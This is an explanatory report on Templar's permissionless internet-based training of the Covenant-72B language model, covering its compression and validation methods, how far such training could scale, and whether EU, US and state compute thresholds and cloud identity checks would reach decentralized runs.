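# What Templar's decentralized pretraining means for compute-based AI governance

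## What did Templar do, and what does compute governance depend on?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which developers run on specialized chips. Compute governance is the set of rules that regulate AI through those chips and the computing power ("compute") they supply. Most of these rules depend on companies training their models in one or a few large data centers, where officials can find them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that a lot of AI policy relies on powerful systems being trained by a very small number of organizations that can each mass huge amounts of compute.

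Templar trains language models on Subnet 3, a division of Bittensor. Bittensor is a blockchain network (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) whose participants earn digital tokens for useful work. In September 2025, Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, began training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The chips belonged to outside contributors, who connected over the internet and did not need approval to join. The team described the finished model in March 2026.

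### Why regulators chose compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments can control compute more easily than the rest. Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because people must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can deny others access, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

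All of this depends on a very concentrated supply chain. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues did not claim that detection is foolproof. An operator can hide a data center underground or inside an industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing.

Governments and researchers have developed four main governance tools that rely on these properties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines the assumptions behind each.

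A compute threshold imposes legal duties once a model's training compute passes a set amount. In the EU AI Act, that amount is 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the total count of arithmetic operations in training). The threshold depends on an identifiable developer who knows the total and reports it truthfully. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud providers to identify who is renting their machines. These rules work best when a large training run appears as one large customer at one provider, but Ansari notes that a customer can spread the work over several providers.

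The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. These controls depend on the assumption that a developer who cannot buy the best chips also cannot get equivalent computing power by smuggling chips, renting access, or pooling weaker chips. Data-center monitoring uses power consumption, heat signatures and providers' records to find training runs, so it depends on training happening at sites large enough to detect.

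According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the case for training thresholds depends on two conditions: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Barnett writes that, for now, the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. Covenant-72B tests whether training needs to happen in such data centers.

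### How the run worked

The main obstacle to training over the internet is bandwidth. In the simplest form of parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others after every step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a model like DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years this way at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Templar's method reduces both how often machines exchange data and how much they send.

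*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training in about 6,200 rounds. Each contributor's machine, or "peer", normally had eight Nvidia B200 chips and held a complete copy of the model. All the copies were identical at the start of a round. Each peer then trained its copy alone, on its assigned share of the text, for 30 steps within a fixed 20-minute window. At the end, it subtracted its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, is the net change from the 30 steps, and it is all that the other peers need.

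For a model of this size, an uncompressed pseudo-gradient would take up about 290 gigabytes. SparseLoCo, the optimizer that Templar's researchers developed, compresses it by dividing it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeping the 64 largest in each block and rounding each of those to 2 bits. It uses another 12 bits to record the position of each number it keeps. Each block therefore shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a reduction of about 146 times, and the whole update comes to about 2 gigabytes.

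Each peer stores the values it has not sent, shrinks them by 5%, and adds them to the next round's update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Peers hold back more than 98% of the values every round, and losing them for good would ruin the training. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo and compared it with DiLoCo, an earlier method in which peers also train alone for many steps but then send full updates. With 16 workers and a 2-billion-parameter model, SparseLoCo gave better results than DiLoCo while sending 6.25% of the values. Covenant-72B's peers sent a smaller share, about 1.6%.

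After compressing its update, a peer uploaded it to a storage account at Cloudflare, a commercial cloud company, where every other participant could read it. A validator then decided which updates to use. Validators are participants who put tokens at risk as a guarantee of honest work, and on Templar they run a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced with a smaller model of 1.2 billion parameters. Its central measure is simple:

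LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is one peer's update, β is a small scaling factor, D is a random sample of training text, and L is the model's prediction error on that text. A positive score means the update improved the model. Scoring every peer in every round would take too much computation, so the validator scores a random few and keeps a running rating of each peer, like a chess rating. It also runs quicker checks on a larger number of peers, such as whether an update arrived on time and whether the peer's copy of the model has drifted from the others.

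Because anyone can join, peers may try to cheat, most obviously by copying someone else's update and collecting the tokens. Gauntlet counters this by assigning each peer its own portion of the data. An honest update should lower the model's error on that portion more than on random text, while a copied update should show no such difference. The software also rescales updates before merging them so that no single peer can dominate the average. These defenses are statistical, and Lidin and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that the scoring could still miss malicious behavior and that a peer with a good rating could still submit a bad update.

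The validator picked at most 20 updates per round. All peers downloaded the same selection, averaged it and applied it to their copies, which made the copies identical again for the next round. This exchange took 70 seconds on average and followed 20 minutes of training, a utilization of about 94.5%. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, was one-seventh the size of Templar's model, but its pauses lasted 8.3 minutes and its utilization was about 82%.

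The Covenant-72B report gives the 70-second figure for peers limited to 110 megabits per second of upload and 500 of download, but uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second would alone take about 145 seconds. The peers probably had faster connections, which are normal in commercial data centers. Their traffic crossed the public internet rather than the dedicated links that join the chips in a large cluster, but a household connection would not have kept up.

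### How big and how good the model is

A standard rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments the model reads. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate the correction. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-twentieth of the EU threshold.

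That total is an estimate. Covenant AI cannot count the tokens exactly, because peers send only their updates and are free to speed up their own software. The company explains in *Checkpoint-One*, its progress report on the run, that it estimates the tokens from the number of peers and the standard workload, and shortens the time window when it notices that peers have become faster. The total probably also leaves out discarded work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator merged 16.9 of them, so about three in ten submissions never entered the model. This creates a new difficulty for any rule that relies on a developer's own figure for training compute, because the developer has only an estimate.

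The table compares the model with INTELLECT-1 and with two models trained in conventional data centers. Lidin and colleagues measured all the scores with the same software. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Training site | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
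| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| K2 | Data center | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 and LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data with different recipes. The results are still good evidence that slow links and anonymous contributors did not spoil the training, since K2, which was trained in a conventional cluster with slightly more compute, performed about the same as Covenant-72B.

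Covenant-72B matches a 2023 model, which puts it far behind the leading models of 2026. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that it is a long way from the frontier, partly because the run used perhaps 160 chips at a time (20 peers with eight each), while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of thousands.

### What was open and what stayed central

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that distributed and decentralized training should be kept distinct because they raise different problems for a regulator. Policy writing often uses the two terms as synonyms. In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Regulators still have a single company to regulate, usually a very large one. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the computers. Kryś and colleagues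 add that no central body coordinates the work, though they note that no training system had fully reached that point by 2025.

INTELLECT-1 had many independent contributors, but its organizers approved each of them. Templar was permissionless, meaning that a user could contribute "without needing approval, coordination, or identification", as Lidin and colleagues put it in the Gauntlet paper. The price of the equipment kept people out, because a peer needed eight B200 GPUs or the equivalent to compete.

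So nobody has a list of who trained Covenant-72B. The blockchain shows at least 70 distinct peer identities over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But there could also have been fewer than 70 operators, because one operator can register several peers.

The contributors were anonymous, but the run still depended on several central points. The validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of peers whose updates counted and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed to join. The 2025 paper presents this as a simplification that later versions could remove. It was a weak point during the 72B run. Covenant AI reported that the validator had been unstable, with problems such as running out of memory, and that this could put peers out of step with one another. The run also depended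 on Cloudflare's storage, which all the updates passed through. The underlying blockchain, Bittensor, may also have been less decentralized than advertised. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI quit Bittensor in April 2026, alleging that co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control of the network. Steeves disputed parts of the account, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

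Covenant AI ran the project much as any developer would. Its team chose the training text. When fewer peers than expected joined, it held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) steady for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress later stalled, it reduced the multiplier on merged updates to the shared model from 1 to 0.65. For the final stretch of training, it switched to a curated mix of instructions, code, mathematics and web text. That mix was little more than 1% of the data but raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, so the model's lead over LLaMA-2-70B on that test came from a decision by the central team. The team then trained the model into a chatbot on its own, offline, using another 14.8 billion tokens.

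A regulator who wanted to halt the run could have approached Covenant AI, Cloudflare or whoever operated the leading validator. The people who supplied the chips would have been much harder to reach, and they are the ones KYC rules and export controls target.

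## How far can training over the open internet scale?

Anonymous contributors matter for compute governance only if they can supply enough computing power to train an important model. In a December 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla concluded that slow connections probably do not rule out decentralized training at the frontier, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

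### Slow connections

The estimate of 5,000 years to train DeepSeek v3 over home connections comes from simple arithmetic. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a machine would have to send and receive 32 bits for every one of the 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second, each update would take about eight days, so all 235,000 would take roughly 5,000 years.

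Developers can shrink both numbers. DiLoCo found that machines could train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Also compressing each update by a factor of 146, as Templar did, would bring the total below a month. Nobody has tried combining 500 steps with such heavy compression on a model this large. With the same compression and Templar's 30 steps between exchanges, the total would be a little over a year.

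Epoch AI makes a similar estimate from INTELLECT-1, whose machines took 100 training steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit updates. Sending 4-bit updates and only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model eight times larger would need about 64 times the compute. Exchanging updates in the background while training continues would allow the model to be twice as large as that, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold.

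The savings reduce quality, and the loss grows with the number of machines. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one node (a machine or cluster holding its own copy of the model) to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, then for N nodes:

compute penalty = 1.5^(log₈ N)

Epoch AI uses this formula to estimate that a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a data center to produce an equally good model. That is a long extrapolation from eight nodes. The formula gives a penalty of 1.8 for Templar's 20 peers, yet Covenant-72B roughly matched K2, which used about 15% more compute. The penalty may be smaller than the formula suggests, or Templar's training data may have been better. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) also treats drift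 between copies of the model as the largest loss of efficiency in most big runs, though one that shrinks as models grow.

Templar's method also requires each peer to hold a complete copy of the model, so larger models need peers with more memory. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next. With this approach, traffic between machines grows in proportion to the model's width, while computation grows with the square of the width, so slow links hurt large models less.

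Two groups tried this in 2026. One was the company Pluralis Research, which trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The team split the model into seven stages and compressed the traffic between them about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The network processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a conventional H100 cluster with the same computing power, and the model was only slightly worse than one trained centrally. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 5% of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

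Macrocosmos, a developer on another Bittensor subnet, attempted a much larger model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company spread 100 billion parameters over 48 A100 chips in five US data centers and reached about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.2% of Covenant-72B's total. The run was also closed to outside contributors. Macrocosmos had opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone in June 2025, but overload and hostile participants brought it down almost immediately.

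Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across machines than pretraining because the machines can work from a slightly outdated copy of the model. They use it to generate many attempts at a task, and the model learns from the ones that score well. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to refine QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model, into INTELLECT-2.

### The supply of chips

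Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year. The largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs in December 2025. If both trends held, the gap would close around the middle of 2031. The decentralized trend is less dependable because it started from tiny experiments that were easy to outgrow.

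In principle, enough chips exist for an open network to match the largest data center. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing power at 15.7 million H100-equivalents (units of one Nvidia H100 chip), of which the largest data center held about 300,000, or less than 2%. But most of these chips belong to companies that have no reason to lend them to an open network. According to Epoch AI's summary, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The same summary now puts the largest data center at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, so an open network would need more chips to match it.

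Folding@home, a project whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, gives a sense of how much of the remaining hardware a network could attract. Epoch AI compares decentralized training with this project, which reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and other models of its generation.

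This estimate is generous because it assumes that Folding@home could sustain its peak throughput for 100 days and that its machines would do as much useful work in training as in simulation. The volunteers' computers worked on separate pieces of a problem, so they never had to keep a shared model synchronized. If synchronization halved the throughput, the total would fall to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's other comparison is Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines cannot train models because their chips can only perform the network's own calculation. So the comparison only shows how much hardware people will buy when they are paid in tokens to run it.

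Bittensor could not pay on that scale. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reported that a 25% fall in the price of Bittensor's token, TAO, erased close to $900 million in April 2026. That implies a total value of about $3.6 billion before the fall, and the network supports many projects besides language-model training.

Epoch AI infers from the two comparisons that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would sustain the current growth rate for three to six years. The lower end is easier to believe because volunteers have already built a network that large.

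### Templar's results against the forecast

Epoch AI lists Templar's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply a much lower useful rate of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round, for a total of 11.8 million tokens. The validator merged an average of 16.9 updates per round, so each round added about 199 million tokens. The useful rate follows from 6 × 72.7 billion operations per token and one round every 1,270 seconds. Counting the rejected updates as well raises it only to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

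Epoch AI does not show how it arrived at its number, which may be the chips' peak speed. Twenty-four peers with eight B200s each would reach roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if every chip ran at its maximum 8-bit rate, which does not happen in real training. Epoch AI's estimate of the room for growth fits the lower figure of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s better, because Folding@home's peak was 35 times that figure but less than 3 times 9 × 10¹⁷. On the lower figure, the frontier data center was more than 4,000 times faster than Templar's network.

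Recent growth in decentralized training compute also looks slower than 20x a year. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, described 16 months later, used 4.8 × 10²³. That is an 8x increase, or about 5x a year, the same rate as the frontier. If both grow at the same rate, decentralized training never catches up.

The time needed to reach a given amount of compute is ln(target ÷ 4.8 × 10²³) ÷ ln(annual growth factor), in years. Counting from March 2026, this gives:

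| Growth in decentralized training compute | Passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times a year | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 5 times a year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Two data points are weak evidence, and a single well-funded project could make either row wrong. Even at the slower rate, decentralized training would pass the EU threshold within about two years of Covenant-72B. The frontier passed 10²⁶ FLOP much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use that much compute was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

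No known decentralized run has exceeded Covenant-72B's training compute in the nine months since March 2026. If compute had grown 20 times a year, the largest run would now be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 5 times a year, it would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴. Some projects have advertised larger parameter counts, but the training in *Orion-100B* was very short, and the 176-billion-parameter run across four internet-connected nodes that Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* in 2026 was a demonstration of the method.

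Large amounts of compute do not guarantee a good model either. Nous Research's Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained by approved contributors, used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions.

Clark thinks distributed training could move the frontier from a few companies with huge amounts of compute to federations of smaller contributors if it catches up, but he regards Covenant-72B as a long way from doing so. He can also imagine many of the models on people's own devices coming from distributed training, while proprietary models trained on far more compute dominate in the cloud. That outcome would fit the growth rates above better than a takeover of the frontier would.

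### The cost of taking part

Covenant AI planned to train on at least 1.2 trillion tokens but finished with about 1.1 trillion, after extending the schedule because too few peers took part. The cap of 20 updates per round limited the size of the run, but the network often failed to supply even that many usable updates, averaging 16.9.

Hardware prices are a likely reason. Cruz, whose company competes with Templar's approach, says renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". At that price, a peer that stayed for all 6,200 rounds would have paid around $110,000. Peers earned tokens, whose value could fall sharply while the rent stayed the same.

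Splitting the model makes it cheaper to take part: a contributor to Orion-100B needs one A100, at about $1.25 an hour. But the computing itself is not clearly cheaper. Three copies of Orion's model, each costing $20 an hour, together processed about 9,000 tokens per second, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Templar's peers achieved about the same FLOP per dollar.

At these prices, renting the chips for a 100-day run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $34 million. Each peer whose update entered Covenant-72B contributed about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the run would need about 285 such peers, with some 2,300 chips between them. A network whose token is worth billions could plausibly fund that. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would cost ten times as much. Training across many nodes also uses compute less efficiently. By the formula above, 10²⁵ FLOP on 285 peers would produce a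 model about as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data center.

Templar's software could not take on the extra peers without changes, because every peer downloads every selected update. With 20 peers, each downloaded about 40 gigabytes per round. With 285, each would download about 570 gigabytes, which would take two and a half hours on a 500-megabit-per-second connection after every 20 minutes of training. Developers could have a server average the updates first, but that would add another central point to the network. They could also recruit fewer contributors with more chips each, but those contributors would be easier to detect.

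### Subnet 3 after Covenant AI

The project that might have tried a larger run broke up within weeks of announcing its success. When Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Jacob Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets. Those payments were the team's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor 'Decentralization Theatre'*. The Block noted that Steeves's first replies did not address the allegation, but later reported that he denied it. Dare said the team would continue decentralized training elsewhere.

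Steeves restarted Subnet 3 within days under the name Teutonic and said it would train a trillion-parameter model. In *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, TAO Daily, a news site that covers Bittensor, quotes him as saying that Templar "forced everyone onto the same hardware" and reports his criticism that it left contributors little to optimize. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gave a schedule of roughly four weeks.

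That schedule was never realistic for a conventional model. Under the common guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in four weeks would take about 700 times the throughput of the Covenant-72B run. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would need much less throughput, but still far more than the subnet had ever assembled.

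The plans soon shrank. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* described a 24-billion-parameter project. The model the subnet completed in August 2026 has 8.6 billion parameters, although its developers market it as 10 billion.

Teutonic also changed what contributors do. Each one takes the current best model, trains it privately by any method and submits the result as a challenger. If the challenger predicts a shared sample of text better by a statistically reliable margin, it becomes the new best model, and its owner collects all of the subnet's token payments until another model beats it. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' model page on the sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the contest ran for 70 days, with 2,163 comparisons and 203 changes of leader.

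The winning model scored 75.3 on MMLU against Covenant-72B's 67.1, and averaged 62.3 against 57.6 over 11 tests. Nobody has reproduced these scores independently. The developers have not named the 12 datasets behind the contest or said whether anyone checked them for the test questions, and contributors could train on any data they liked. Test questions in the training data may therefore explain part of the lead over Covenant-72B.

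The contest is weak evidence of how far internet training can scale, because the contributors never pooled their machines. Any one of them could have trained a challenger in an ordinary data center. They also weren't required to record how much computing they used, so the model's total training compute is even harder to establish than Covenant-72B's.

Subnet 3's next model is sparse, with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active for each token. When the Hugging Face user greyAll reposted the model's description in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* in August 2026, the parameters were still random numbers because training had not begun. There is no public sign that the trillion-parameter run ever started.

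## Do compute thresholds and cloud identity checks reach a run like Templar's?

Covenant-72B was trained with far too little compute to trigger the rules for frontier models. It probably falls under the basic duties in the EU's AI Act, which start at a much lower compute threshold.

The Act sets some duties for anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers to the public, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It has no figure for the lower tier, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B took 4.8 ×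 10²³ FLOP to train, almost five times that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, California has passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York has passed the RAISE Act. Both laws use the same threshold.

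| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Covenant-72B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | 4.8 times above | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 21 times below | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 208 times below | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 208 times below | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
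| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 208 times below | No longer in force |

The EU AI Act's duties for model providers began on August 2, 2025, before Covenant AI released its model, and the Commission could fine providers from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement against model providers went ahead, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

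The duties of Covenant-72B's provider are light because the Act exempts open-source models from much of the lower tier. Providers of these models need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, let anyone use, change and share them, and charge nothing for access. Covenant AI published the parameters of Covenant-72B, so it probably qualifies if its license meets those terms. The project earned tokens from Bittensor, but the guidelines define monetization by what users must give in exchange for the model, and the tokens did not come from users.

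Providers of open models must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant AI could do both, because its own team chose the text. The team behind Teutonic, Subnet 3's later contest, would struggle to write an accurate summary, because contributors trained on whatever data they liked.

### Counting compute from many contributors

Splitting a run among many machines does not reduce its compute total under the AI Act. When a developer makes a model by averaging or merging several sets of parameters, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce all of them, as well as any existing parameters the developer starts from. Templar's peers averaged their updates every round, so the compute each peer contributed to the model counts toward one total.

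It is less clear whether the updates that Templar's validator rejected, about three in ten, count toward the thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changes in the model, which seems to exclude rejected updates. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Their closest example is a developer who generates 100 samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to make the selection.

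By that reasoning, Templar's rejected updates would count too. If the published total leaves them out, including them would raise it from 4.8 × 10²³ to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This 44% increase would not change Covenant-72B's legal position, but it is larger than the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow, so a project close to a threshold would need to know whether rejected updates count.

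Timing is another problem. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training ends. The Act is written on the assumption that developers know this early because they allocate their computing power in advance. Covenant AI could not do that, because its computing power depended on how many peers joined. Under the guidelines, providers should still keep checking their total during training, which Covenant AI could have done roughly by counting the updates it merged.

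### Who is the developer?

The candidates are Covenant AI, the peers, the validators and the people who bought Bittensor's tokens.

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Giving the model away counts as putting it on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. Under the Commission's guidelines, when different people or organizations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

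Covenant AI fits the definition either way, because it ran the project and published the model under its own name. The peers and validators helped make the model but did not release it as their own, and buying tokens is even further from developing a model. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 should not change this, because the duties fall on the company that released the model, not on the network.

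California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and has used or intends to use that much computing power. In a large enough run, the obvious candidate would again be the company that organizes it, because even a Templar peer that took part in every round supplied only about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The organizer might argue that it never "used" chips belonging to strangers, but companies that train on rented chips do not own them either.

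The California law would still require little of a project like Covenant AI. Its main requirement, a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. A decentralized project could pass 10²⁶ FLOP with very little revenue because its contributors pay for the chips.

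The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so it would affect an organizer like Covenant AI much more. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the organizer would have to test the model for systemic risks and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Templar's design makes that protection nearly impossible because every peer holds a complete copy of the model and nobody knows who the peers are.

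An organizer could comply more easily by approving its contributors, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1. It could also split the model so that no contributor holds all of it, as Pluralis Research did, but it would still have little control over the security of contributors' machines. The threshold can therefore bind a decentralized run that has a named organizer, though complying would probably make the run less open.

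### If nobody is in charge

A network without an organizer would be much harder to regulate. Suppose anonymous contributors agreed on a training plan, trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and posted it online from an anonymous account. The AI Act would still apply, but the Commission would have nobody to send a request or a fine to. It could treat the group as a consortium, but the group would have no office or turnover.

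The Commission could easily find the other companies that would handle the model, but its guidelines don't make them responsible for it. If someone uploads a model to a public repository, the uploader is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. A business that builds a product on the model has duties for that product, but the original developer normally remains the model's provider. The business becomes the provider only if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market or the business retrains the model substantially. The guidelines set the retraining threshold at one-third of the original training compute, which for Covenant-72B would be 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

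The Commission could close part of this gap by holding the first identifiable business that offers an anonymous model in the EU responsible for it. People could still download the model and run it themselves. Kryś and colleagues point out that a fully peer-to-peer network might also run its models on its members' machines, leaving no obvious company that regulators could order to shut them down.

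No run of Covenant-72B's size has worked this way. Even Teutonic, which gave contributors far more freedom than Templar, had a founder who announced its plans and an account that published the result.

### What cloud providers can see

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules could reach Templar peers that rent their chips, but peers that own their chips have no cloud provider to check them. To a cloud provider, a peer looks like any other customer renting one eight-chip server. The provider knows the account and payment method and can measure how much data the server sends and receives, but it can't tell from this that about 20 servers at other companies are training the same model.

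A know-your-customer (KYC) rule that applies only above a high compute threshold would miss Templar's peers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A single Templar peer would take roughly 800 years to perform that many operations.

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the department when one of them was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

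Executive Order 14110 temporarily defined the models that cloud providers would have to report as those that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, on machines in a single data center with very fast connections between them. No run spread over the internet would have met that definition, however large. A foreign peer would have had to identify itself to its cloud provider, but the provider would have had nothing to report. American peers would not have faced an identity check.

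The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order and told officials to review everything done under it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, described the rule's fate as uncertain in early 2025. The identity checks kept part of their legal basis because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. But the proposal had not become binding by July 2025, when Kryś and colleagues wrote that work on KYC was moving too slowly to deal with compute structuring.

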